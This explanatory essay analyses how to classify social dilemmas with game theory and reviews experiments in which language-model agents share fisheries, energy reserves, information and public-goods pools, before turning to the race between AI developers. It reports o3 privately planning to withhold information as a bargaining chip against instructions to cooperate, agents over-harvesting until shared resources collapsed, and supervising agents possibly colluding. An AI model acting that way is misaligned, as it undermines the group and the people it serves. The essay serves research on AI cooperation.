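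Players who cared only about their own money would have defected in all eight games, so the index must reflect something else that matters to people. Gächter and colleagues suggest several possibilities, including a dislike of unequal results and a wish to do what is best for the pair. But the index is a blunt summary of these motives. If the gap between the temptation and the sucker's payoff is fixed, a rise in greed lowers the index as much as an equal rise in fear. In the experiments, fear had no reliable effect, and greed mattered only for people who played several games and could compare them. A larger gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection consistently raised cooperation.

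### One set of incentives, three games

The second method uses only what each player gains by switching, not how players rank the outcomes. In 1996 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley studied what they called potential games. An exact potential assigns each outcome a number so that whenever one player switches and the other stays put, the number changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff.

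The prisoner's dilemma has such a potential, which is *c* times the number of defectors. With the standard payoffs, the potential is 0 if both cooperate, 1 if one defects and 2 if both do. Lecture notes by the economist Muhamet Yildiz (*Potential Games*, 2024) list the same numbers for a dilemma with payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0, because a player always gains 1 by defecting there too.

In a game where each player's payoff equals the potential, both players get 1 for every defector, so both want as many defectors as possible. Their incentives to switch are the same as in the prisoner's dilemma. In this sense, the prisoner's dilemma, where the players' interests looked mostly opposed, is equivalent to a game of pure common interest.

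The same incentives can support classifying a game as either common interest or conflict. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, identify a class of games, including the standard prisoner's dilemma, whose incentives match both a common-interest game and a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. In the zero-sum version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains 1 by defecting and loses 1 if the other defects.

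| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Shared goal | Zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Only the second defects** | 0, 3 | 1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| **Only the first defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Both defect** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

In all three games, a player gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Mutual defection is the only inefficient outcome in the first game and the only efficient one in the second, while every outcome in the third is efficient. Incentives to switch therefore determine what self-interested players will do, but not whether the outcome is efficient.

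The games differ in how each player's choice affects the other. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) separates these effects from the incentives. Applied to the standard dilemma, its method gives each player 0.5 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, then adds 2.5 if the other player cooperates and 0.5 if the other defects. A lone defector, for instance, gets 0.5 + 2.5 = 3. The harm of defection lies entirely in the drop in this second amount from 2.5 to 0.5. The player who suffers that drop cannot prevent it by changing his own choice, so it has no influence on what he does.

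Their method also has a third part, which they say represents conflicts between the players' interests. They have in mind games like matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Whatever the coins show, one player wants to turn his over, so the game never settles. In the standard prisoner's dilemma this third part is zero, and both players settle on defection.

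The stag hunt and Chicken have no conflict of this kind either, because every symmetric game with two players and two choices has an exact potential. Some asymmetric prisoner's dilemmas do have a little of it. In an example from Yildiz, the second player gets 2 instead of 1 when both defect, so he gains 2 by defecting against a defector but only 1 by defecting against a cooperator. No exact potential fits those payoffs, though a looser kind of potential still rises whenever either player switches to defecting.

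Candogan and colleagues think their split is more natural than one into shared and opposed parts, because adding a payoff that a player cannot influence changes the shared and opposed parts but not the incentives. Under the Kalais' method, for example, the second of the three games above is wholly shared, the third is wholly opposed and the first is a mixture, although the players would act identically in all three.

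A defender of the Kalais' split can draw the opposite conclusion from this argument. If payoffs that a player cannot influence make a pasture a tragedy rather than a success, then a measure that leaves them out misses the source of the problem. Candogan and colleagues acknowledge how much these payoffs matter for efficiency. They prove that changing only these payoffs can turn any game into one whose efficient outcomes are exactly its equilibria, not counting equilibria in which players choose at random.

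### Comparing one player's payoffs with another's

Another weakness of the Kalais' split is that averaging two people's payoffs only makes sense if both use the same units. Suppose we multiply all of the second suspect's payoffs by 10. He still ranks everything as before and would make the same choices, even among gambles. But the average is now highest, at 15, when the first suspect keeps quiet and the second confesses. In the shared part, the second suspect now gains 4 by confessing, whereas before he gained 0.5 by keeping quiet, so the change of units has reversed which choice serves their shared interest.

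Dawes designed his definition of a social dilemma to avoid this kind of comparison. The Kalais deal with it by assuming that players measure payoffs in money, can pay each other and care only about the expected amount. These assumptions are more realistic for two companies than for a driver and a cyclist with sore lungs.

The change of units doesn't affect the cooperation index, because the index can be calculated from one player's payoffs alone. For the second suspect it is (20 − 10)/(30 − 0), still 1/3, though it no longer equals the ratio of a shared pull to an opposed one. The game also still has a potential, which now rises by 1 when the first suspect confesses and by 10 when the second does, and nobody has to decide whether those amounts are comparable.

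### What each measure can tell us

Kalai and Kalai designed their split to help people divide the gains from an agreement. In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), they describe two hot-dog sellers who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first seller earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. Each does best at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and earn $300 and $100. If the second seller went to the airport instead, they would earn $600 and $80, which is $280 more in total but $20 less for the second seller.

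The split suggests a price for the second seller's help. In the shared part, the best they can do is $340 each. In the opposed part, both go to the beach, where the first seller gains $100 and the second loses $100. Adding the two parts gives $440 for the first seller and $240 for the second, so the first should pay the second $160 to go to the airport. This is a sensible answer if the sellers can sign a binding contract, but the method assumes they have one, so it does not show whether they need it.

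A potential is more useful for predicting what happens when there is no contract. Players who take turns switching to whatever gives them a higher payoff will keep raising the potential until they reach an equilibrium. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses a game's closeness to a potential game to study when such adjustment settles. In the prisoner's dilemma it settles quickly, with the potential rising from 0 to 1 to 2 as the players move from mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An observer who sees agents smoothly reach a stable pattern therefore can't conclude that they had a common interest in it.

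Existing classifications use these two kinds of information to different degrees. Hammond and colleagues look at how the players rank the outcomes, which is enough to distinguish the three games in the table. The loose sense of "coordination failure" also depends only on outcomes, since it requires only that everyone could have done better. Stein's dilemma of common interests depends on both kinds, because incentives alone would not distinguish the suspects from two people who are glad to defect and have no use for a treaty.

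One person can call the prisoner's dilemma a conflict because each player's best outcome is the other's worst. Another can reply that the players' incentives are never opposed, since each wants to defect whatever the other does. Both are right about the payoffs, but the payoffs don't determine which of these facts the word "conflict" should describe.

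## What causes commons to collapse in experiments with AI agents

The users of a commons may ruin it because their interests clash, because they misjudge how fast the resource grows back, or because each expects the others to use it up. Several research teams have let groups of AI agents share a simulated resource, and some of their experiments help distinguish these causes.

### Fishing in GovSim

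*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation. Five copies of a language model share a simulated lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons, but it never recovers if less than 5 tons remain. A run lasts at most 12 months. In two other versions with the same arithmetic, shepherds share a pasture and factory owners pollute a river.

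The five agents can each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons they leave will double to 100. But if one agent catches 11 tons a month while the other four catch 10, the lake is empty by the end of the sixth month.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, running each five times per resource. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53 per cent of its runs. Others, including Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku, used up the resource in the first month of every run, so each agent averaged 20 tons out of a possible 120.

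The instructions in GovSim told every agent to maximise its own income over the long run, but a patient, selfish fisherman would not ruin a lake that the others were conserving. If the other four catch 10 tons each, he can take the remaining 60 at once and get nothing afterwards, or take 10 a month and have 120 after a year. In an open-ended game, restraint is better for him if he values each month's catch at least 0.83 times as much as the previous month's. If the others are all trying to catch everything, however, leaving fish in the lake only gives them more to take, so emptying it at once is also an equilibrium. A collapse could therefore come from mistrust, impatience or arithmetic errors.

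Some evidence suggests that commons collapse because agents fail to calculate how much they can safely take. To get agents to consider "what if everybody does that?", Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Groups then survived four months longer on average. In the fishery, Claude 3 Haiku went from surviving one month to surviving the full twelve in every run. The added sentence also included the safe limit, so the agents may have responded to the number rather than the moral idea. Either way, the payoffs had not changed, and an agent skilled at cheating would already have worked out the limit.

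Without the extra sentence, Llama-3-70B apparently did not calculate the limit when choosing a catch, although it was able to. In a separate test on the fishery, it got the limit right every time when the question told it to assume equal catches, and 76 per cent of the time otherwise. Yet it emptied the lake in the first month of every run. When the extra sentence was included, the fish stock lasted all 12 months every time.

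Piatti and colleagues also removed the monthly conversation for the four most successful models. The share of catches above the sustainable limit rose from about 24 to 45 per cent, but groups survived only about a month less on average, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o's fishery lasted the full year with or without conversation, but Claude 3 Opus's survival time in the pasture fell from 10.2 months to 2.3.

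In another test, a newcomer indifferent to whether any fish were left joined four ordinary GPT-4o agents. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and the average catch roughly halved. A real difference in goals can damage a commons, but many of the original groups collapsed without such a newcomer.

### Newer models

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that GPT-5 lasted all 12 rounds in each of five runs of a game adapted from GovSim. GPT-4o and even GPT-4o-mini did the same, so the adapted game may be easier than the original.

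Recent models still struggle when the resource is scarce. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) used a GovSim fishery in which each of five agents needed 7 tons a round. An agent that catches less must cover the shortfall from its savings, and it drops out permanently if it can't. Rehm ran eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times each at three levels of scarcity. The results below are for groups that could talk but could not pass laws.

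| What the lake can supply (the group needs 35 tons a round) | Groups that lasted 12 rounds and lost nobody to poverty | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tons a round | 52.5% | 3.1 |
| Falls over time, but averages 35 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Falls to 28 | 0% | 0.5 |

In the harshest setting, fishing alone could not feed all five agents, so losing one would not indicate poor cooperation. But 28 tons would still have fed four, and on average fewer than one survived.

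New instructions can prevent many collapses without changing the payoffs. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim on Qwen3.5-35B without communication, with 50 games for each resource. When each agent looked at the situation and chose the most useful action, groups lasted 26.5 per cent of the 12 rounds on average. Yuan and colleagues then told the agents to work out first whether they had to divide the resource among themselves, and to act on that division. Groups lasted 85.2 per cent of the rounds with these instructions.

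Telling agents to predict what the others would do and respond to it helped much less, with groups lasting 32.2 per cent of the rounds. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first, which resembles the fear in a stag hunt. But their own method prompts agents to consider what the task requires of the team, so it may have changed the agents' goals as well as their understanding. Separating the two effects requires knowing what selfish agents would have done if they had understood the game.

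### Four households and an energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues made that calculation for the experiment they describe as a coordination failure. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 play households that produce and use electricity. By day, each household has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh), which it can store in its battery or give to a shared reserve. At night it needs 10 kWh, but it can reduce this by up to 3 kWh by switching things off. It uses its battery first, then requests more from the reserve. If the reserve runs short, every household gets the same fraction of its request and buys the rest from the grid at a high price.

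A household that switches nothing off is 2.75 kWh short each night, so the four together need 11 kWh. The reserve can hold 60 kWh and starts with 30. Like a fish stock, it renews fastest when half full and not at all when empty. In the main conditions, the researchers kept the households' needs the same and varied only the speed of renewal, so that demand ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 times the maximum the reserve could regain in a day.

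Each agent's instructions were to keep its own electricity on throughout the run. They included a warning that heavy use would reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but no request to cooperate. The agents could not communicate or see one another's past choices, and they did not know that a run lasted 24 rounds. There were 180 runs, ten for each model in each of six conditions.

The table shows how far the reserve fell, on average, below the half-full level at which it renews fastest. A score of 0 means it never fell below that level, and 1 would mean it was always empty. The last two columns show what self-interested users would have done, depending on how much weight they gave to the next round.

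| Demand relative to peak renewal | GPT | Gemini | Grok | Self-interested users, weight 0.90 | Self-interested users, weight 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 1.2, with faster renewal and higher demand | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0 |

The agents preserved the reserve as long as renewal could keep up with demand. At the original demand, which was 1.2 times peak renewal, agents with low reasoning effort nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. This hurt the agents themselves, because they made more than 93 per cent of their purchases from the grid in the second half of the run.

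The households could have saved the reserve by using only slightly less electricity. At this level of scarcity, the reserve regains at most 9.17 kWh a day, so together they needed to cut their use by about 1.83 kWh, or 0.46 kWh each, out of the 3 kWh that each could switch off.

The households' interests partly clashed, since each would have liked the others to do the saving. But Grok may not have been calculating how to leave the saving to others. If each household stored its whole surplus, switched nothing off and drew whatever it still needed, the reserve would run dry in round 14, ignoring wear, and requests in the first 12 rounds would average 1.11 times peak renewal. In Grok's runs, the reserve first ran dry after 14.3 rounds on average, and requests in the first 12 rounds also averaged 1.11 times peak renewal.

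### What selfish users would have done

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated two benchmarks. In one, a planner sets the same rule for all four households, chosen to give the group the best electricity service over time. In the other, each household chooses the rule that is best for itself, given what the others do. In both, buying a kWh from the grid counts as twice as bad as switching off a kWh of use, and the reserve is valued only for the electricity it provides.

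When the next round counts 0.95 times as much as the present one, both the planner and the self-interested users preserve the reserve in every condition. At 0.90, the planner preserves it in the four main conditions, but the self-interested users drain it when energy is scarce. Self-interest alone therefore does not explain the collapse, because selfish users who were patient enough would have avoided it.

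A loss counts half as much as a present one if it is about 14 rounds away at a weight of 0.95, or about seven at 0.90. With demand at 1.2 times peak renewal, the reserve ran out between rounds 14 and 20 on average, depending on the model, so the loss from overuse came late enough for an impatient user to discount it heavily. The self-interested users stop draining the reserve once the weight reaches 0.94.

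The agents' choice to drain the reserve may be defensible. Even a patient user may have a weight of 0.90 if he expects only ten rounds, and nobody told the agents how long the run would last. An agent that guessed ten rounds would have had sound selfish reasons to drain the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not claim to have measured how much weight the models give to the future.

The last row of the table is evidence against this defence. The researchers sped up renewal and raised total demand from 11 to 16.2 kWh, which kept demand at 1.2 times peak renewal. Self-interested users with a weight of 0.90 would have let the reserve fall only a little, but all three models let it fall more than three times as far. A lower weight might match the models' behaviour, but the published calculations stop at 0.90.

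More reasoning effort also gave mixed results. More effort cut Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.10 when demand was 1.2 times peak renewal, which suggests that Gemini had overlooked something at low effort. GPT's score rose from 0.39 to 0.46, which was not statistically significant, and Grok's stayed at 0.58.

The self-interested benchmark is only approximate. The search for it stopped when no rule it found could improve any household's result by more than about 5 per cent, so a better rule may exist. Each household also had to follow fixed proportions throughout, so it could not draw freely at first and then switch appliances off once the reserve was dry. Doing so would have halved the loss from running out. The benchmark may therefore exaggerate how much a selfish household would do to save the reserve.

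Even with a perfect benchmark, the cause of the decline would remain uncertain. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that limited planning, a partial misunderstanding of renewal and a failure to coordinate could each have produced it. The agents could not talk, so the experiment also doesn't show whether they would have made an agreement or kept it.

### When helping is free

In the energy experiment, agents could gain by taking more. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests cooperation without that incentive. Ten copies of a model each hold some of 100 pieces of information, and each has two tasks that require pieces held by others. Agents face no penalty for sending a piece, and they keep a copy. The instructions tell all the agents to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. With perfect play, the agents would complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

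Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved 79 per cent of that and Claude Sonnet 4 achieved 65 per cent. OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17 per cent, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50 per cent. General ability did not predict the result across the eight models tested, although that is a small sample.

To separate unwillingness from lack of skill, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time.

| Share of perfect play | Normal game | Software answers every request | Software makes every request |
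|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79% | 89% | 99% |
| **o3** | 17% | 95% | 15% |
| **o3-mini** | 50% | 92% | 17% |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 6% | 14% | 30% |

When software answered its requests, o3 did very well, so it knew how to ask for information and finish tasks. It did badly when it only had to answer others. In 39 per cent of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and it called one piece of information a good bargaining chip. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes. GPT-4.1-mini, unlike o3, did poorly even when software answered every request.

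The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. In the normal game it answered 95 per cent of requests, which does not look like unwillingness. The software sent requests every round to every agent that held a missing piece, so o3-mini may have struggled with the volume. The method doesn't separate the two causes as clearly as the table suggests.

Neither the payoffs nor the instructions gave o3 a reason to bargain. Under Hammond and colleagues' classification, which is based on the agents' assigned goals, this is miscoordination because all ten agents had the same goal, even though o3 behaved as if the others were rivals.

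### When helping is costly

In a public goods game, self-interest conflicts with the best outcome for the group. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play one for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. If all seven belonged to the same pool, each contributed token brought the group 1.6 tokens but returned only 0.23 to the agent that gave it.

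Each agent also has 20 tokens that it can spend on rewarding or punishing others. An agent that keeps these tokens ends the round with 52 tokens if everyone contributes everything and 40 if nobody contributes. A selfish agent playing a single round would contribute nothing.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Free riders (5 tokens or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 18.7 | 0% |
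| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 0% |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 51% |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 69% |
| **o3-mini, low reasoning effort** | 9.3 | 7% |
| **o3-mini, high reasoning effort** | 12.6 | 30% |

The first two models answer without long reasoning, and the others are reasoning models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily increase cooperation. That is fair, but it would be too strong to say that reasoning causes free-riding. With more reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed more on average, even though more of its agents were free riders. All of these models are now old.

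Of the models in the table, o1-mini came closest to the selfish prediction. Its agents earned an average of 39.8 tokens a round, almost exactly what they would have earned if nobody had contributed. A clash of interests is a plausible explanation here, but not a certain one, because the prompts were deliberately written without a goal, so the agents had no instruction to be selfish.

### Two comparisons before naming the failure

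These experiments suggest that researchers should compare what the agents did with what would have been best for the group, and with what competent, self-interested agents would have done, before calling a collapse a conflict or a coordination failure.

*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) includes a game with both benchmarks. Four agents each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared pool. Each token is worth 2.3, minus 0.025 for every token the group takes. The pool becomes worthless if the group takes 92 or more.

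| Each agent takes | Each earns | Best change for one agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5 (best for the group) | 13.2 | Take about 29 and earn 20.7 |
| 18.4 (self-interest) | 8.5 | None |
| 23 (collapse) | 0 | Take 11.5 and earn 3.3 |

Agents that take about 11.5 each are cooperating, even though any one of them could gain by taking more. If they take about 18.4 each, their behaviour is consistent with a conflict of interests. At 23 each, any one of them would earn more by taking less, so self-interest alone does not explain their behaviour. Selfish agents could still take too much if they wrongly predicted what the others would take. If each expected the others to take only 11.5, each would take about 29, and together they would ruin the pool.

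Agents sometimes cooperate more than self-interested players would. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that LLM agents tended to cooperate in a game about sharing network resources and in one about competing firms, when the prompts covered several rounds and did not present the game as zero-sum. But in the game between firms, cooperation hurts customers, as price fixing does.

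The comparison depends on using the right benchmarks. The best outcome for the group has to be one it can reach. In Rehm's harshest fishery, all five agents could survive only if they had savings to draw on. The self-interested benchmark depends on how long the agents expect to play, and there may be more than one. In GovSim, a selfish group could either conserve the lake for years or empty it in a month.

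Grok's use of the energy reserve closely matched that of self-interested users with a weight of 0.90, but it also matched a rule that ignores the future entirely, so a good match is not enough to identify a motive.

Researchers can better identify why agents overuse a resource by changing one thing at a time. Agents that stop once they know the safe limit had probably misunderstood the problem, while a clash of interests is more likely if they stop only when overuse no longer benefits them. Yadav and colleagues tried both kinds of change. A bonus for each piece of information sent, worth a tenth of a task, raised o3's output by 191 per cent, while a short list of instructions on when to ask, send and submit raised it by 83 per cent. For GPT-5-mini, which had also answered poorly when software made the requests, the instructions raised output more than the bonus did (99 per cent against 75).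 Both models improved with either change, so their failure to help may have had more than one cause.

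## Which remedies each classification suggests

Yadav and colleagues could try a bonus and a list of instructions on the same agents and see which helped more. Designers often have to choose a remedy before they have such results, and what they call the problem may influence their choice.

For miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues suggest research on communication, norms and conventions, and modelling other agents. For conflict, they suggest research on incentives, trust, principles for choosing among equilibria, cooperative dispositions, the governance of agents, and how agents should reason when they face near-copies of themselves.

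### A shared pool of processors

Suppose four AI agents run jobs on the same pool of processors, with the same incentives as in pasture (a). An extra job is worth 4 to the agent that submits it, but it slows the pool and lowers the payoff of all four agents by 1.5 each, so the submitting agent's net gain is 2.5.

A designer who calls this miscoordination would first give the agents a channel for announcing their jobs. Hammond and colleagues add that agents may need a protocol and must understand messages in the same way. If messages are too slow, the designer could give each agent a fixed quarter of every hour, or train the agents to predict one another's demand. These remedies suit agents that one company owns and scores on their combined result, because an extra job then lowers every agent's score by 2. If the agents serve different owners, each agent still gains 2.5 from running an extra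 job, even with these remedies.

A designer who calls it conflict would try to change the gain itself.

| Remedy | In the pool | What would remove the gain of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Incentives** | Charge for each extra job | A fee above 2.5 |
| **Trust and commitment** | Each agent promises to hold back if all the others promise too | A promise that no agent can withdraw |
| **Cooperative dispositions** | Train agents to care about one another's losses | A weight above 56% of what they give their own |
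| **Agent governance** | Write quotas into the owners' contracts | An expected penalty above 2.5 |
| **Reasoning about copies** | Each agent treats its own choice as evidence of what the others will do | Its restraint makes each of the others over 56 percentage points likelier to hold back |
| **Choosing an equilibrium** | Agree on a fair way to share out the permitted jobs | Nothing, since this settles only who gets what |

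A fee smaller than the damage a job does to other agents can let through jobs that leave the group worse off. An extra job does 6 of damage to the group, including 4.5 to the other three agents. If the fee is 4.5, an agent will submit only jobs worth more than 6 to it. With a fee of 3, it would also submit a job worth 5, and the group would lose 1.

Some of these remedies are still mostly theoretical. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that methods for teaching agents to reward one another had worked only with fairly simple agents, and not yet with language models. They also doubt that remedies will help if they require changing the goals of agents that self-interested companies develop independently. For example, a company that trained its agent to care about other customers' jobs would be giving up some of its own jobs.

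### Two kinds of norm

The same classification can lead to different remedies, however. Bisconti and colleagues class harms like the tragedy of the commons as miscoordination, but their remedy goes well beyond communication. They propose "Institutional AI", in which a system of agents contains its own rules and checks. Some agents make the rules, some interpret them and others carry out tasks. Agents also rate one another's compliance, and those with poor ratings lose influence.

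In the pool, a poor rating might send an agent to the back of the queue. If the agent lost more than 2.5 from the delay, it would no longer gain from an extra job, so the rating would work as a sanction. Bisconti and colleagues offer this as a sketch for later experiments, intended for every risk in their taxonomy. They also warn that supervising agents may share the biases of the agents they watch, or collude with each other, so they recommend dividing authority among them.

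Hammond and colleagues include norms as a remedy for both miscoordination and conflict. For miscoordination, they want norms that agents can read and that someone can enforce. For conflict, they mention norms that reward or punish behaviour, often by transferring payoffs between agents.

A convention that only selects an equilibrium needs no punishment. Suppose the pool has two servers with room for two jobs each, and the agents agree that the odd-numbered ones will use the first server. An agent that ignores this slows down its own job. A norm against extra jobs in the original pool does need a penalty, which must exceed 5 if monitors catch only half the offenders.

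A designer can tell the two apart by suspending the penalties, because the agents will keep using the right server but start submitting extra jobs again. Many rules, such as quotas, serve both purposes: they let agents know what to expect of one another and give a monitor something to enforce. This is why Stein's pairing of games with remedies is more useful here than the word "norm".

### Two readings of the race between AI developers

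Companies that build the most advanced AI models face a similar choice of remedies. Suppose two of them each decide whether to take time over safety or race ahead with less care.

| Payoff to one company | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| **Both are careful** | 2 | 3 |
| **It races and the other is careful** | 3 | 2 |
| **Both race** | 1 | 1 |
| **It is careful and the other races** | 0 | 0 |

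The games differ only in whether a company would rather overtake a careful rival or be careful alongside it.

That may depend on how dangerous the company thinks racing is. Suppose the market is worth 10. The companies split it evenly if they go at the same pace, but if one races alone, it gets 8 and its rival gets 2. Each company that races has a chance *r* of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

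Against a careful rival, racing is worth 8(1 − *r*) and being careful is worth 5, so racing is better if *r* is below 37.5 per cent. Against a rival that races, racing is worth 5(1 − *r*)² and being careful is worth 2(1 − *r*), so racing is better if *r* is below 60 per cent. The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is below 37.5 per cent and in a stag hunt when it is between 37.5 and 60 per cent. Above 60 per cent, each does best to be careful whatever the other does.

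A disaster could be worse than losing a market, though. If it counts as −40 instead of 0, the thresholds drop to 6.25 and about 6.7 per cent. The game is then a stag hunt only in the narrow range between them, so a small disagreement about the risk can separate a company that would always race from one that never would.

### How the developers describe it

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. They said that companies and countries are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This fits both the miscoordination and the conflict readings, since being careful alone has a payoff of 0 in each.

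Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, leans towards treating the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and called for companies to coordinate on limits. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him within a day, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier. This support doesn't show which game the companies are in, because players in both games prefer joint restraint to a race.

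One reason to deny that the race is a dilemma at all is that the market may reward care. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible companies attract better staff and rivals copy them. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. If a reputation for care were worth 1.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff from being careful would rise from 2 to 3.5 when the rival is careful, and from 0 to 1.5 when the rival races. Racing brings 3 and 1 in those cases, so care would be the better choice either way and there would be no dilemma.

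Amodei does not go that far. He calls the race to the bottom very real and wants legislation as well. He also concedes that his strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is therefore drawing its rivals into both races.

Another argument is that stopping together would be no better than racing. Amodei thinks a complete halt is undesirable because it would delay great benefits and because authoritarian states must not win the race. On that view, nobody loses by failing to agree on a halt, so there is no dilemma over stopping. But he believes a slower pace would be better for everyone, so he can still hold that there is a dilemma over slowing down.

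A third argument starts from the danger to the racer himself. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who ought to stop the car. Such a driver has reason to stop whatever other drivers do. Unlike the driver, though, a company that stops is still exposed to disasters its rivals cause.

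StanislavKrym (2026), commenting on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, used this point to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If a company thinks a good outcome is 80 per cent likely when it builds the technology quickly but only 60 per cent likely when a rival does, it has reason not to stop alone. But every company can believe this about itself, and then they all race because each trusts its own judgement.

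### What each reading predicts

| Remedy | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| **One company visibly slows first** | Its rival races anyway, for 3 rather than 2 | Its rival slows too, for 3 rather than 2 |
| **Both pledge to be careful** | Each gains 1 by breaking the pledge | Each loses 1 by breaking it, but may doubt the other |
| **Outsiders verify the pledge** | Helps only if cheating leads to a penalty or retaliation | Enough, if each learns that the other is complying |
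| **The law punishes racing** | Works if the expected penalty is above 1 | Mainly reassures |

Suppose six companies are in a stag hunt, each decides independently, and a single company that races spoils the result. Being careful is then a company's best choice only if it is about 87 per cent confident that each rival will also be careful. With only one rival, the threshold is 50 per cent.

Anthropic has since tried moving first. Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to improve later models' capabilities.

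Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the median estimate of forecasters at the AI Futures Project is that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The forecasters expect that the 14-day wait, if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

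*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Sixty days is the low end of what Amodei wants the law to require. A wait of that length has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

Both could be right, because Amodei is talking about how far a company might fall behind its rivals, while the forecasters are talking about how much time the world might gain. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma could also make a modest sacrifice that improves its reputation, so the delay is weak evidence for a stag hunt. A matching delay by a rival would be stronger evidence, but by early December it was too soon to expect one.

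Rivals would also have to believe that the delay is real. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell the delay from a normal cycle, in which a company finishes pretraining one set of models and moves on to later stages. Someone replied that a whistleblower would expose a fake delay. Yet another commenter trusted Amodei to keep his word unless superintelligence was only months away, which is again the problem of a known last round.

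To address such doubts, Amodei proposes letting outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, citing the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. He would be right in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt the evaluators might be enough without penalties. Amodei also wants legislation, so he and Karpf differ mainly over how much the evaluators can achieve before it passes.

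#### The accord and the bills

The White House has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September. On 3 December they agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with no penalty for missing the date. This could work in a stag hunt, provided that the companies learn what one another's auditors find, since findings kept inside a company would not reassure its rivals.

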